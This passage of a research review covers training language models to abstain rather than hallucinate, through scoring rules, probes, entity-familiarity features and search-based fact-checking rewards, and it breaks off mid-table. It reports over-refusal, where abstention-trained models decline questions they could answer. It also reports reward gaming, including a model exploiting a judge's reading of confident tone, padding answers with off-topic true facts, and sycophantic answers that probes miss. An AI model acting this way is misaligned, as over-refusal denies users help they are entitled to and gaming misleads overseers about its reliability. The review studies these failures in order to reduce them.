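A model whose chance of being right is p can expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, for example, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. The table gives the expected score from answering at four thresholds:

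| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Blind guess at a birthday | 60% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.003 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −3.0 | 0 |

The top row is an ordinary test, where even a blind guess beats abstaining.

Many training experiments apply the same rule with different numbers. Adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which choice is best. Kang and colleagues' rewards of 2, 0 and −3 therefore set t at 0.6, and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 set it at 0.5.

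The rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't ensure the model knows its own chance of being right. Someone also has to know the correct answer to every training question, so the rule, like any other form of feedback, needs a checked sample.

Using the rule directly as a training reward has proved difficult. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, each with a randomly chosen t stated in the prompt. The model learned to refuse more often, but its refusal rate changed little with t. It refused too often even at t = 0, when errors carried no penalty.

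Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw a smaller model abstain on every training problem when abstaining earned 0.4 points and a correct answer earned 1. A model that solves fewer than 40% of its problems does better on average by giving up on all of them. Once it almost always gives up, it produces too few correct answers for training to reinforce. Arora and colleagues changed what training maximises to

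(1 − c) × log(probability of a correct answer) + c × log(1 − probability of an error)

where c is the value of abstaining. The first logarithm falls without limit as correct answers become rarer, so the pressure to solve problems never fades. With this change, the model solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%.

### Self-assessment and R-Tuning

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an early test of whether a model can assess its own knowledge. The researchers showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability the model assigned to "True" as a measure of its confidence.

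Terven and colleagues recently applied this method to Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the scores were much too high. When the researchers showed only answers above a threshold of 65% or 85%, 36% of them were wrong. Adjusting the scores with 500 checked questions cut the error rate to 23%, but the system then answered only a fifth of the questions.

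R-Tuning, a method from 2024, uses what a model gets right and wrong to build training data:

1. Ask the model questions with known answers.
2. Mark the questions it gets wrong as outside its knowledge.
3. Fine-tune the model to answer the other questions and to express uncertainty about the marked ones.

This addresses the mismatch OpenAI described when it launched ChatGPT, because the examples now depend on what the model knows instead of what the trainer knows. But the examples fit only one version of one model, so developers have to collect new ones for the next.

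Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared R-Tuning with a filter that doesn't change the model. Like Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, it relies on how well repeated answers agree, but it withholds whole answers instead of single claims. Across three models and three sets of questions, 29.0% of the R-Tuned models' answers were wrong, compared with 23.6% of the filtered answers when the filter let through the same number.

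TruthRL, a newer method based on reinforcement learning, got 26.9% of its answers wrong, compared with 31.3% for the filter at the same answer rate. Its advantage came from getting more answers right, as it was no better at choosing when to abstain. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL left unanswered and 84.6% of those that the filter left unanswered. The information needed for abstaining was therefore available before any abstention training, as Sutskever's argument requires, and a simple program outside the model could use it as well as TruthRL did.

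### Biographies of people outside the training set

Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, came closest to testing whether restraint learned on some people carries over to others. They worked with three models of about 7 billion parameters and took 7,207 people with Wikipedia pages for training and another 932 for testing. The method had five steps:

1. The model wrote ten biographies of each person in the training set.
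2. A program split the biographies into atomic claims.
3. A filter removed the claims that it judged to be false.
4. Another language model joined the remaining claims into a new text. If no claims were left, an admission of ignorance took its place.
5. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these texts and asked it for biographies of the 932 test people.

They compared two filters. One checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia page. The other was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the network while it processes a claim to predict whether the claim is true. The researchers trained the probe on claims about 250 other people, labeled by a program that compared the claims with Wikipedia. Apart from steps to match the length of the training texts, the version with the probe needed outside facts about only those 250 people. At Min and colleagues' price, having people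 check one biography of each would cost $1,000.

The results for one of the models, Mistral-7B, were as follows:

| Training texts | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Opening sections of Wikipedia pages | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| The same, with only the claims the probe accepted | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| The model's own texts, with claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
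| The model's own texts, with only claims Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| The model's own texts, with only the claims the probe accepted | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on true reference texts did hardly any better than training on random selections from the model's own writing. Newman and colleagues suspect that many claims in the reference texts were unfamiliar to the model, and that it therefore learned to make claims about unfamiliar people. This agrees with Gekhman and Kang's findings on short questions. Removing unfamiliar claims from the Wikipedia texts raised the score by 12 points, even though the removed claims were true.

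The probe also worked better than the comparison with Wikipedia, although it let more false claims into the training texts. Its advantage was generally largest for subjects that appear rarely in a big public collection of web text. But the researchers also looked at about 100 claims on which the filters disagreed, and those that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed, so the model may have become more accurate partly by becoming vaguer.

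Random selection accounts for 24 of the 47 percentage points gained, and choosing which claims to keep accounts for the other 23. Shorter answers contain fewer errors because, as Min and colleagues found, accuracy falls towards the end of a biography. The random version also used some information about truth, since the number of claims it kept for each person depended on how many the other filters had accepted. This may explain why it too learned to abstain.

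The trained model also gave much less information. Before training, a typical biography contained roughly 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones. Afterwards it contained about 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported, and the model wrote no biography for 29% of requests. A user who mainly wants to avoid false statements would prefer the trained model, but one who plans to check every claim might prefer the original.

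The other two models improved by similar amounts. The share of supported claims rose from 25.5% to 62.1% for Gemma 7B and from 31.6% to 65.9% for Llama 2 7B. However, Gemma abstained on about half of the requests, while Llama 2 abstained on only 12%. A program did all the scoring, and it probably counted some true claims as unsupported because of gaps in Wikipedia.

Newman and colleagues then tested whether the restraint would carry over to other subjects. They repeated the method with plots of books and films and with definitions of medical terms, and tested each trained model on all three subjects. The table shows the share of Mistral-7B's claims that the reference texts supported when the probe chose the training claims:

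| Trained on | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Biographies | 76.6% | 59.7% | 53.6% |
| Plots | 68.6% | 70.9% | 52.0% |
| Medical terms | 56.8% | 54.1% | 68.8% |

Training on another subject always helped Mistral-7B, though less than training on the subject itself. Llama 2 improved in five of the six transfers. The exception was training on medical terms, which lowered its accuracy on plots from 47.4% to 46.4%.

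Abstention did not always carry over to other tasks. After training on biographies, Mistral-7B never declined to define a medical term, but it made 24 claims per definition instead of 66, so brevity may explain much of its improvement on definitions. Brevity cannot explain the improvement on plots, where the supported share of claims rose from 13.6% to 59.7% even though the model made about ten claims per answer both before and after training.

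### From mathematics and trivia to other questions

Biographies and plot summaries are both texts about a named subject, so a model could treat them alike. Mathematics is less like recalling a birthday, because a model can work out the answer to a problem. It is also practical for training because a program can mark the answers, so no trainer has to look anything up.

After their direct use of the scoring rule failed, Wu and colleagues had the model state its confidence p along with each answer, and averaged a rescaled version of the rule over all thresholds. Under the resulting reward, a correct answer earns 2p − p² and a wrong one loses p², so the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. For example, on a problem that the model has a 20% chance of solving, stating 20% earns 0.04 points on average, while stating 90% loses 0.45.

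Researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. It got about 6% right both before and after training. Before training, it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 56% of the time, hardly better than chance. After training, this rose to 70%, compared with 84% for GPT-5. On very hard mathematics problems, the trained model reached 90% on the same measure.

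Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill models can learn separately from facts. Their results support this for ranking answers, but the model's stated confidence was still far too high. If it had withheld every answer with confidence below 50%, it would have chosen correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions, up from 14%. Always abstaining would have been correct on 94%. The model gave a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence on at least 40% of the questions.

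Arora and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics alone. On competition problems, its most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct ones by only 3.1 percentage points. They then tested the model on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should abstain from answering, drawn from history, medicine and other fields. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are lower for models that abstain too rarely or too often. The trained model scored 0.677 at its most cautious setting, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary chat model of the same size.

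AbstentionBench's questions, though, lack essential information, contain a false premise or have no known answer, so they mostly test for something other than missing knowledge. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model to decline such questions and explain what was missing. A trainer can write these examples without knowing anything about the model, because the right response is the same for every model. The right response to a question about Kalai's birthday depends on the model, since one may have learned the date and another may not.

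Terven and colleagues tested a narrower gap that is more relevant to unchecked facts. They trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and tested it both on new TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into Google. They tried four versions of reinforcement learning. They also trained a selector, a separate copy of the model that learned from 8,000 marked answers which ones to show. The scoring rule was the usual one multiplied by 1 − t, and the table averages the results at thresholds of 65% and 85%:

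| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: share of answers wrong | Natural Questions: answered | Natural Questions: share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

The trained systems' restraint carried over to Natural Questions, where they answered far less often than the original model and got a smaller share of their answers wrong. But to meet the rule at these thresholds, a system can get no more than 35% or 15% of its answers wrong, and every method scored below zero on Natural Questions, so never answering would have scored higher. On TriviaQA, the selector clearly beat a simple confidence filter. The differences between the four versions of reinforcement learning changed direction from one training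 run to another, so the experiment does not show which is best.

Part of the poor result comes from the marking. The program marked an answer wrong unless it matched a reference answer, apart from small differences in form. A person reviewed a sample with help from ChatGPT and judged 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong to be correct. The researchers deliberately chose a mixed sample, so this error rate may not apply to all answers marked wrong. After these corrections, the selector's score on Natural Questions was close enough to zero that it may have done no worse than never answering. Marking errors can also harm training, because a model penalized for a correct answer learns to withhold it.

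*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) also reports trouble with transfer. Its models were trained to reason about questions involving time and to recognise when no valid answer existed. They learned both skills on questions like those in training but generalised poorly to other domains.

### Training a large model to abstain

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes abstention training in Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that the company built mainly for coding and reasoning. The procedure had four steps:

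1. A program wrote short questions based on documents from Beam's pretraining text. One asked which Texas newspaperman people credit with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler).
2. An earlier version of Beam answered each question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. From these answers the developers built a fine-tuning set, two thirds abstentions and one third correct answers, because the model rarely abstained without prior examples.
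3. For reinforcement learning, the developers removed questions whose 16 sample responses all earned the same reward, since these teach the model nothing. They picked the rest evenly from five levels of difficulty.
4. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and an error 0. An automatic judge compared answers with reference answers that the developers had verified by web search.

These questions made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks. On questions held out of training, confident errors became rarer, while accuracy on questions that Beam already knew stayed about the same. However, the test of known and unknown questions had only 117 items. Of the questions that Beam declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort before the training and only 12% afterwards. Other models have this problem too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites AbstentionBench's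 finding that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse.

An earlier version of the reward scored confident correct answers above hedged ones, and confident errors below hedged ones. Reflection dropped it because the judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. A confident tone can therefore mislead automatic judges as well as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers.

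Reflection says that the training taught Beam no new facts and reduced wrong answers without increasing right ones. The finished model scored 10.8 on AA-Omniscience, a test whose index combines correct answers, errors and abstentions. Among other open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6.6 and GLM 5.3 scored 22.6. The training questions came from pretraining documents, so Beam had probably been trained on most of the answers at least once. The results are therefore better evidence about weakly remembered facts than about facts missing from its training data.

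### Refusing questions the model could answer

Abstention training can also make a model decline questions that it would have answered correctly. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, measured this by training Llama 3 8B on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about how things are related. The table shows the share of questions that the model answered correctly and without marking itself unsure:

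| Test questions | Before training | After R-Tuning | After An and Xu's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

R-Tuning made the model lose about a sixth of its correct answers on the kind of question it had trained on, but between 62% and 78% of them on other kinds. The model had apparently learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge within Pararel, but then treated much of everything else as unknown, including questions it could have answered correctly.

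An and Xu's own method loses far fewer correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The method rewards the model for marking an answer "sure" if at least half of the ten agree with it, and "unsure" otherwise. An additional reward for correct answers discourages the model from repeating the same false answer. Even so, the model kept fewer than 60% of its correct answers on Natural Questions.

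A model trained to abstain can decline questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, even when it has documents to consult. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model before and after a type of abstention fine-tuning called Trust-Align, and the model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The fine-tuned model declined 395 of these questions, 43% of which the original model had answered correctly. Across the three fine-tuned models in that test, better abstention always came with fewer attempts to answer. None clearly improved on the trade-off that other models already offered.

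Newman and colleagues warn that if a model has less information about people of a certain gender or race, it may learn to decline questions about them disproportionately often.

Developers can correct excessive caution more easily with a filter outside the model, because they can move its cut-off. An answer rate set by training is much harder to change. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models with three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine comparisons. They got the best results by training a model only to answer correctly and then adding a filter. With a probe as the filter, 26.0% of the answers were wrong, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL at the same answer rate.

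### Long answers

The choice between answering and abstaining works better for a question about one birthday than for a request for a biography. If a biography makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If a test counts the biography as wrong when any claim is false, and sets the confidence threshold t at 0.75, the model should withhold the whole biography, even though nine or ten of its claims are probably right.

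*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested existing abstention methods on five sets of questions that call for long answers. Its score combines the share of claims that web sources support with the number of supported claims. Abstention training cut Qwen3-8B's average score from 65.6 to 30.2, and its score on biographies from 39.9 to 21.9. A refusal scores zero, so the figures exaggerate the harm for users who would rather have no answer than a partly false one. They do show how much correct information the training removes along with the errors.

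Luo and colleagues had more success training the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before answering, and to base its answer on the reliable steps. An automatic checker with access to a search engine produced the training labels. GPT-5 then rewrote the example answers to remove or soften anything based on an unreliable step. With 5,000 training prompts, Qwen3-8B's average score rose to 69.1 and its score on biographies to 49.7.

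Wu and colleagues left doubtful claims in the answer and highlighted them for the reader. Their model learned to state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, although the training data recorded only whether the final result was right. In one version, the model's overall confidence was that of its least certain step, so a wrong result trained it to identify the step most likely to be at fault. On 100 very hard problems, a correct step then received higher confidence than a wrong one 79% of the time, up from 62%. This method avoids checking each step, but it needs a final result that can be marked right or wrong. A biography has no such result, so its claims still need separate checks.

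## What model internals show about unfamiliar names

Newman and colleagues' models learned to decline requests for biographies of people outside the training set. For a rule to carry over like this, the model's internal state has to be similar for everyone it doesn't know. Otherwise, it would have to learn when to decline one name at a time. Suppose one signal appears inside the network whenever a name is unfamiliar. If training links that signal to "I don't know" for a few hundred people, the link will also affect questions about anyone else whose name triggers the signal, including people no trainer has ever looked up.

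Researchers can search for such a signal because a network's internal activity consists of numbers. A network processes text in a series of steps called layers, and at each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear with a recognisable topic or situation, such as basketball or an apology. In a method called steering, researchers switch a feature on by adding its pattern to the numbers while the model is running, or switch it off by subtracting the pattern. If the model's answer changes, the feature can influence that answer.

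### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million features, and traced which features led to an answer. They then tested their explanations by steering the original model.

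When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. But when they removed the chat format and had the model simply continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The traces suggested that the chat model decides whether to answer as follows:

1. Features that respond to any question from a user switch on a group of "can't answer" features, so the model starts out inclined to decline.
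2. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, strengthen that inclination.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, switches on "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the other two groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

An obscure person therefore needs no feature of their own. The model declines because nothing suppresses the default.

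Steering could reverse both answers. Switching on the "known answer" features made Claude name an apparently random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features sometimes made it answer the question about Jordan with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They describe their cases as "existence proofs", and their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples therefore don't show how often this mechanism prevents an invented answer.

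### A distinction that chat training reuses

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found features for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

Across all four subjects, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One was active for LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names across subjects were in the middle layers. When Ferrando and colleagues tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" ones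 less often.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any chat training, but switching on the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smallest model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they altered the network so that it could no longer produce the feature's pattern, it declined far fewer. They infer that chat training reused a distinction the model had already learned. Google's developers had included examples of declining in the chat training, and those examples may have only needed to teach the model to decline. This is close to Sutskever's description of what human trainers contribute.

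The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. When the model answers a question about a player, later parts of the network normally attend to the name and retrieve facts linked to it. Switching on the feature reduced attention to the name, even when the player was famous.

### Steering and normal operation

A feature may control a behaviour when researchers push it to an extreme, yet have little effect in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on Ferrando and colleagues' features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. They confirmed that the features separate known names from unknown ones, and that strong steering makes the model decline more questions about unknown names (79%, up from 33%). But setting the "unknown" feature near the top of its normal range changed this refusal rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

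They also swapped values between pairs of questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. If a feature explains why the model declines more often for unknown names, swapping its value should reproduce or remove that difference. They did the same with a broader pattern, the average difference in internal activity between known and unknown names:

| What they swapped | Model | Difference reproduced when the known name gets the unknown name's value | Difference removed when the unknown name gets the known name's value |
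|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| "Known" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Broader pattern | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Broader pattern | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

The effects of the single features were too small to distinguish from zero. The broader pattern had larger effects, which differed by model. In Llama, it was almost enough to make the model decline, but removing it at that one point had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. A shared signal for unfamiliar names therefore probably exists, but it seems more widely spread than the single features that Ferrando and colleagues steered.

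*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar signal in the newer Gemma-4-12B. Pushing the signal further towards "unfamiliar" for well-known names made the model decline to answer more often. Among well-known athletes, most of the questions it declined were about those whose names registered as less familiar. Among unknown and invented athletes, however, the strength of the signal did not predict which questions the model would decline. That depended on a separate pattern in later layers, so a model can register a name as unfamiliar and still answer.

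Not every model declines by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. It declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Another 153 questions concerned obscure facts that had probably been in the training data, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. It got two thirds of these wrong and declined none. Qwen had apparently learned to decline questions about recent dates, which does not prevent errors about obscure people from the past.

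Steering Qwen towards declining made it start every answer with words such as "As of", but only 30% of those answers became refusals. Steering it the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers almost unchanged. The pattern seems to control whether the model attempts an answer, without affecting which facts it has stored. Kazei suggests that the default depends on the training a model receives after pretraining. If so, developers could choose that default, but they won't necessarily connect the base model's shared signal to abstention.

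### Known names and unknown facts

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers running the experiment. Lindsey and colleagues found that Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features that Michael Jordan's name activates. When they suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined the question about Karpathy too. Recognising his name had apparently suppressed the model's default of declining, even though it had no paper of his to name.

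A model that has read many of Kalai's papers may recognise his name without having learned his birthday, so it could make the same kind of error. The more a model has read about someone, the less a rule based on familiar names will protect against errors about facts the model hasn't learned.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how far this limits detection and training. A model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city often appear together in its training text. To separate such errors from plain guesses, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the question. They classed an error as association-based if the block changed the model's output more than it did, on average, for correct answers. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and made 1,406 association-based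 errors and 7,381 other errors.

Given a correct answer and an error not based on associations, a classifier using the model's internal activity could tell which was which 91% to 93% of the time, depending on which part of the activity it used. When the error was based on associations, the rate was only 58% to 69%, where 50% is chance. Some of the resemblance between association-based errors and correct answers comes from the way Cheang and colleagues sorted them, but they also found it in parts of the network that the sorting did not use.

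They then trained the model to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made other errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined:

- 82% of those on which it had previously made other errors;
- 28% of those on which it had made errors based on associations;
- 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly.

From 1,000 examples, the model learned a rule that it applied to most unfamiliar cases outside the training set, but it also gave considerably fewer correct answers. Training on 1,000 errors based on associations worked much worse, and the model declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

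If the first set of rates held for all 12,293 questions, wrong answers would fall from 8,787 to about 2,300 and correct ones from 3,506 to about 2,500. Errors based on associations would rise from 16% of all errors to about 43%. These errors are most common for well-known subjects, where they made up 14% of answers, compared with 1% for the least-known. The figures suggest that many of the errors left after tuning would concern famous people, and trainers have good sources for checking those. Bender had predicted that the remaining errors would probably concern obscure matters.

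A model may contain signals about the whole question as well as the name. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers. In pairs of one wrong and one right answer, it was more active before the wrong one 73% of the time. The feature also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

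### Where truth probes transfer

The classifier in Cheang and colleagues' test is a probe. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also used a probe, which was trained on claims about 250 people and then selected claims about thousands of others. If probes also work on subjects they weren't trained on, checking a sample of claims can help detect errors far outside that sample.

How well a probe transfers depends on how different the new subject is. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all ask for general facts, but not between these and questions on biology or mathematics. Training a probe on every set except the one being tested did not solve the problem. The patterns in the model's internal numbers that marked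 right answers in different fields were nearly at right angles to one another, so learning one gave little information about the others.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found better transfer than Azizian and colleagues did, with probes in Llama 3.3 70B that carried over between definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Part of the difference may be that they used short statements written to be true or false, whereas Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers. A probe trained on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets together worked well on each, and Azizian and colleagues' probe did much better when its training included the field it was tested on. Developers may therefore need checked examples from every broad type of question, which is still far fewer than one for every fact.

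The choice of training examples also affects how well a probe transfers. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on word definitions, which cover many topics, transferred better than probes trained on city locations. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on exam questions than probes trained on those questions. But a trivial change in wording can make a probe fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes reading a network's early layers classified simple statements almost perfectly, but misclassified nearly all statements containing "not". Probes reading the middle layers remained accurate.

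A high score can be misleading if the probe has only learned to recognise hard questions. In Kazei's test, for example, a question that mentions 2025 is likely to get a wrong answer, which can be predicted from the wording alone. Kazei compared each probe with classifiers that saw only the question. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe beat them by 25 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B but by only 4 for Qwen3-1.7B. The lead was only about 6 points for a larger Qwen model, so size doesn't explain the gap. When Kazei applied the probes to other question sets, Llama's kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while those for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs. Llama 3's developers had trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal, but three model families are too few to establish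 the cause.

Probes are weakest when a model gives an answer because someone wants to hear it. Ying and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that an expert user believed a particular answer, and collected cases in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could barely tell these cases from ones in which the model kept its answer. Given one case of each kind, they ranked the two correctly 62% of the time, compared with 74% for the same model before chat training. Feedback that teaches a model to say what checkers would accept might therefore also make the resulting falsehoods harder to detect from the model's internals. Probes trained on examples of this behaviour did detect it, so developers who want to catch it need to include such examples in their labelled sample.

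## Experiments that replace human checkers with machines

Newman and colleagues used a program to check facts in their experiment by comparing each claim with Wikipedia. Other researchers have used such programs in reinforcement learning to check every answer the model writes during training. If the results are accurate, the number of claims checked no longer depends on how many people a developer can hire.

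### From an answer to a reward

Most automatic checkers follow the procedure that Min and colleagues used for biographies. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, looks for evidence on the web instead of in Wikipedia, so it can also deal with subjects that have no encyclopedia page. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned a later checker of this type, VeriScore, into a training reward at Meta. For each question, training goes through these steps:

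1. The model writes four answers.
2. A second language model lists the claims in each answer that somebody could verify.
3. A program searches Google for evidence on each claim.
4. The second model reads the results and marks each claim as supported or unsupported.
5. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one.
6. An algorithm makes answers that scored above the average of the four more likely, and the others less likely.

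Suppose an answer describes Kalai as a computer scientist who has worked at Microsoft Research and whose birthday is 15 June. If the search confirms the first two claims but not the third, the answer scores 2/4, or 0.5. Without the date, it scores 2/3, or 0.67. The model learns to leave out the date, even though neither a trainer nor the checker has the correct date.

Checking facts by machine takes a lot of computing. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that checking one answer with VeriScore took about 33 searches and involved reading 334,000 to 336,000 tokens. This took almost four minutes when the steps ran one at a time, or 11 seconds when they ran in parallel. Meta's version took less than 5 seconds, with 32 graphics processors reserved for the checker. Speed matters because the model can't learn from its answers until they have been scored.

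Meta trained on about 4,000 questions, so the checker scored about 16,000 answers. Having people check them at $4 each would have cost $64,000, which Meta could easily afford. But the checking would have taken 2,700 to 4,300 hours, and the researchers repeated the training with five different rewards.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* proposes a reward that needs no searches during training. It combines checklists prepared in advance with a trained model's score for truthfulness, and took 57 seconds per answer without parallel processing. This takes less work than searching, but it means a trained model is again scoring new claims without looking them up.

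### The first training experiments

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had 7-billion-parameter Llama models write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people. Min and colleagues' automatic checker scored the biographies, and in each pair about the same person, the researchers treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so they could collect up to 13,320 comparisons without a human rater.

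They then had the models write biographies of 59 other people. In the trained Llama 2's biographies, 89.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 74.8% for Meta's chat version, which was trained by RLHF on human ratings. The trained model made slightly fewer correct claims per biography than the chat version (17.1 versus 19.0) and far fewer incorrect ones (2.0 versus 6.4). On medical questions, it made more correct claims than the chat version, and a larger share of its claims were correct (78.3% versus 63.6%).

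Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, attached rewards to individual statements, so that a false statement would not lower the reward for the true ones around it. They trained Vicuna, another model with 7 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions and tested it on biographies. The average score rose from 34.7% to 47.4%. Correct claims per biography rose from 15.7 to 18.1 and incorrect ones fell from 27.7 to 19.2, but the share of requests the model answered fell from 83% to 69%. Training on general-knowledge questions therefore also made the model more restrained when writing biographies.

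### Saying less, or saying something easier

The reward in step 5 doesn't measure how much the user learns. An answer with 30 supported and 5 unsupported claims earns 30/36, or 0.83, while an answer with 8 supported claims and no unsupported ones earns 8/9, or 0.89. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less. This happened in a preliminary stage at Meta, where the model learned to imitate the most accurate of its own answers and the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

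Reinforcement learning for precision alone (the share of claims that are supported) led to a different form of reward gaming, in which the model made more supported claims than before but some had little to do with the question. In an early experiment at Meta, a model asked about Leon Wildes described him as an immigration attorney, wrote that it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

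Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested two additions to the reward. One grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims, so that detail pays. The other is a bonus of 0.1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. The table gives averages over six sets of questions:

| What the reward measured | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Judge preferred it to the original model |
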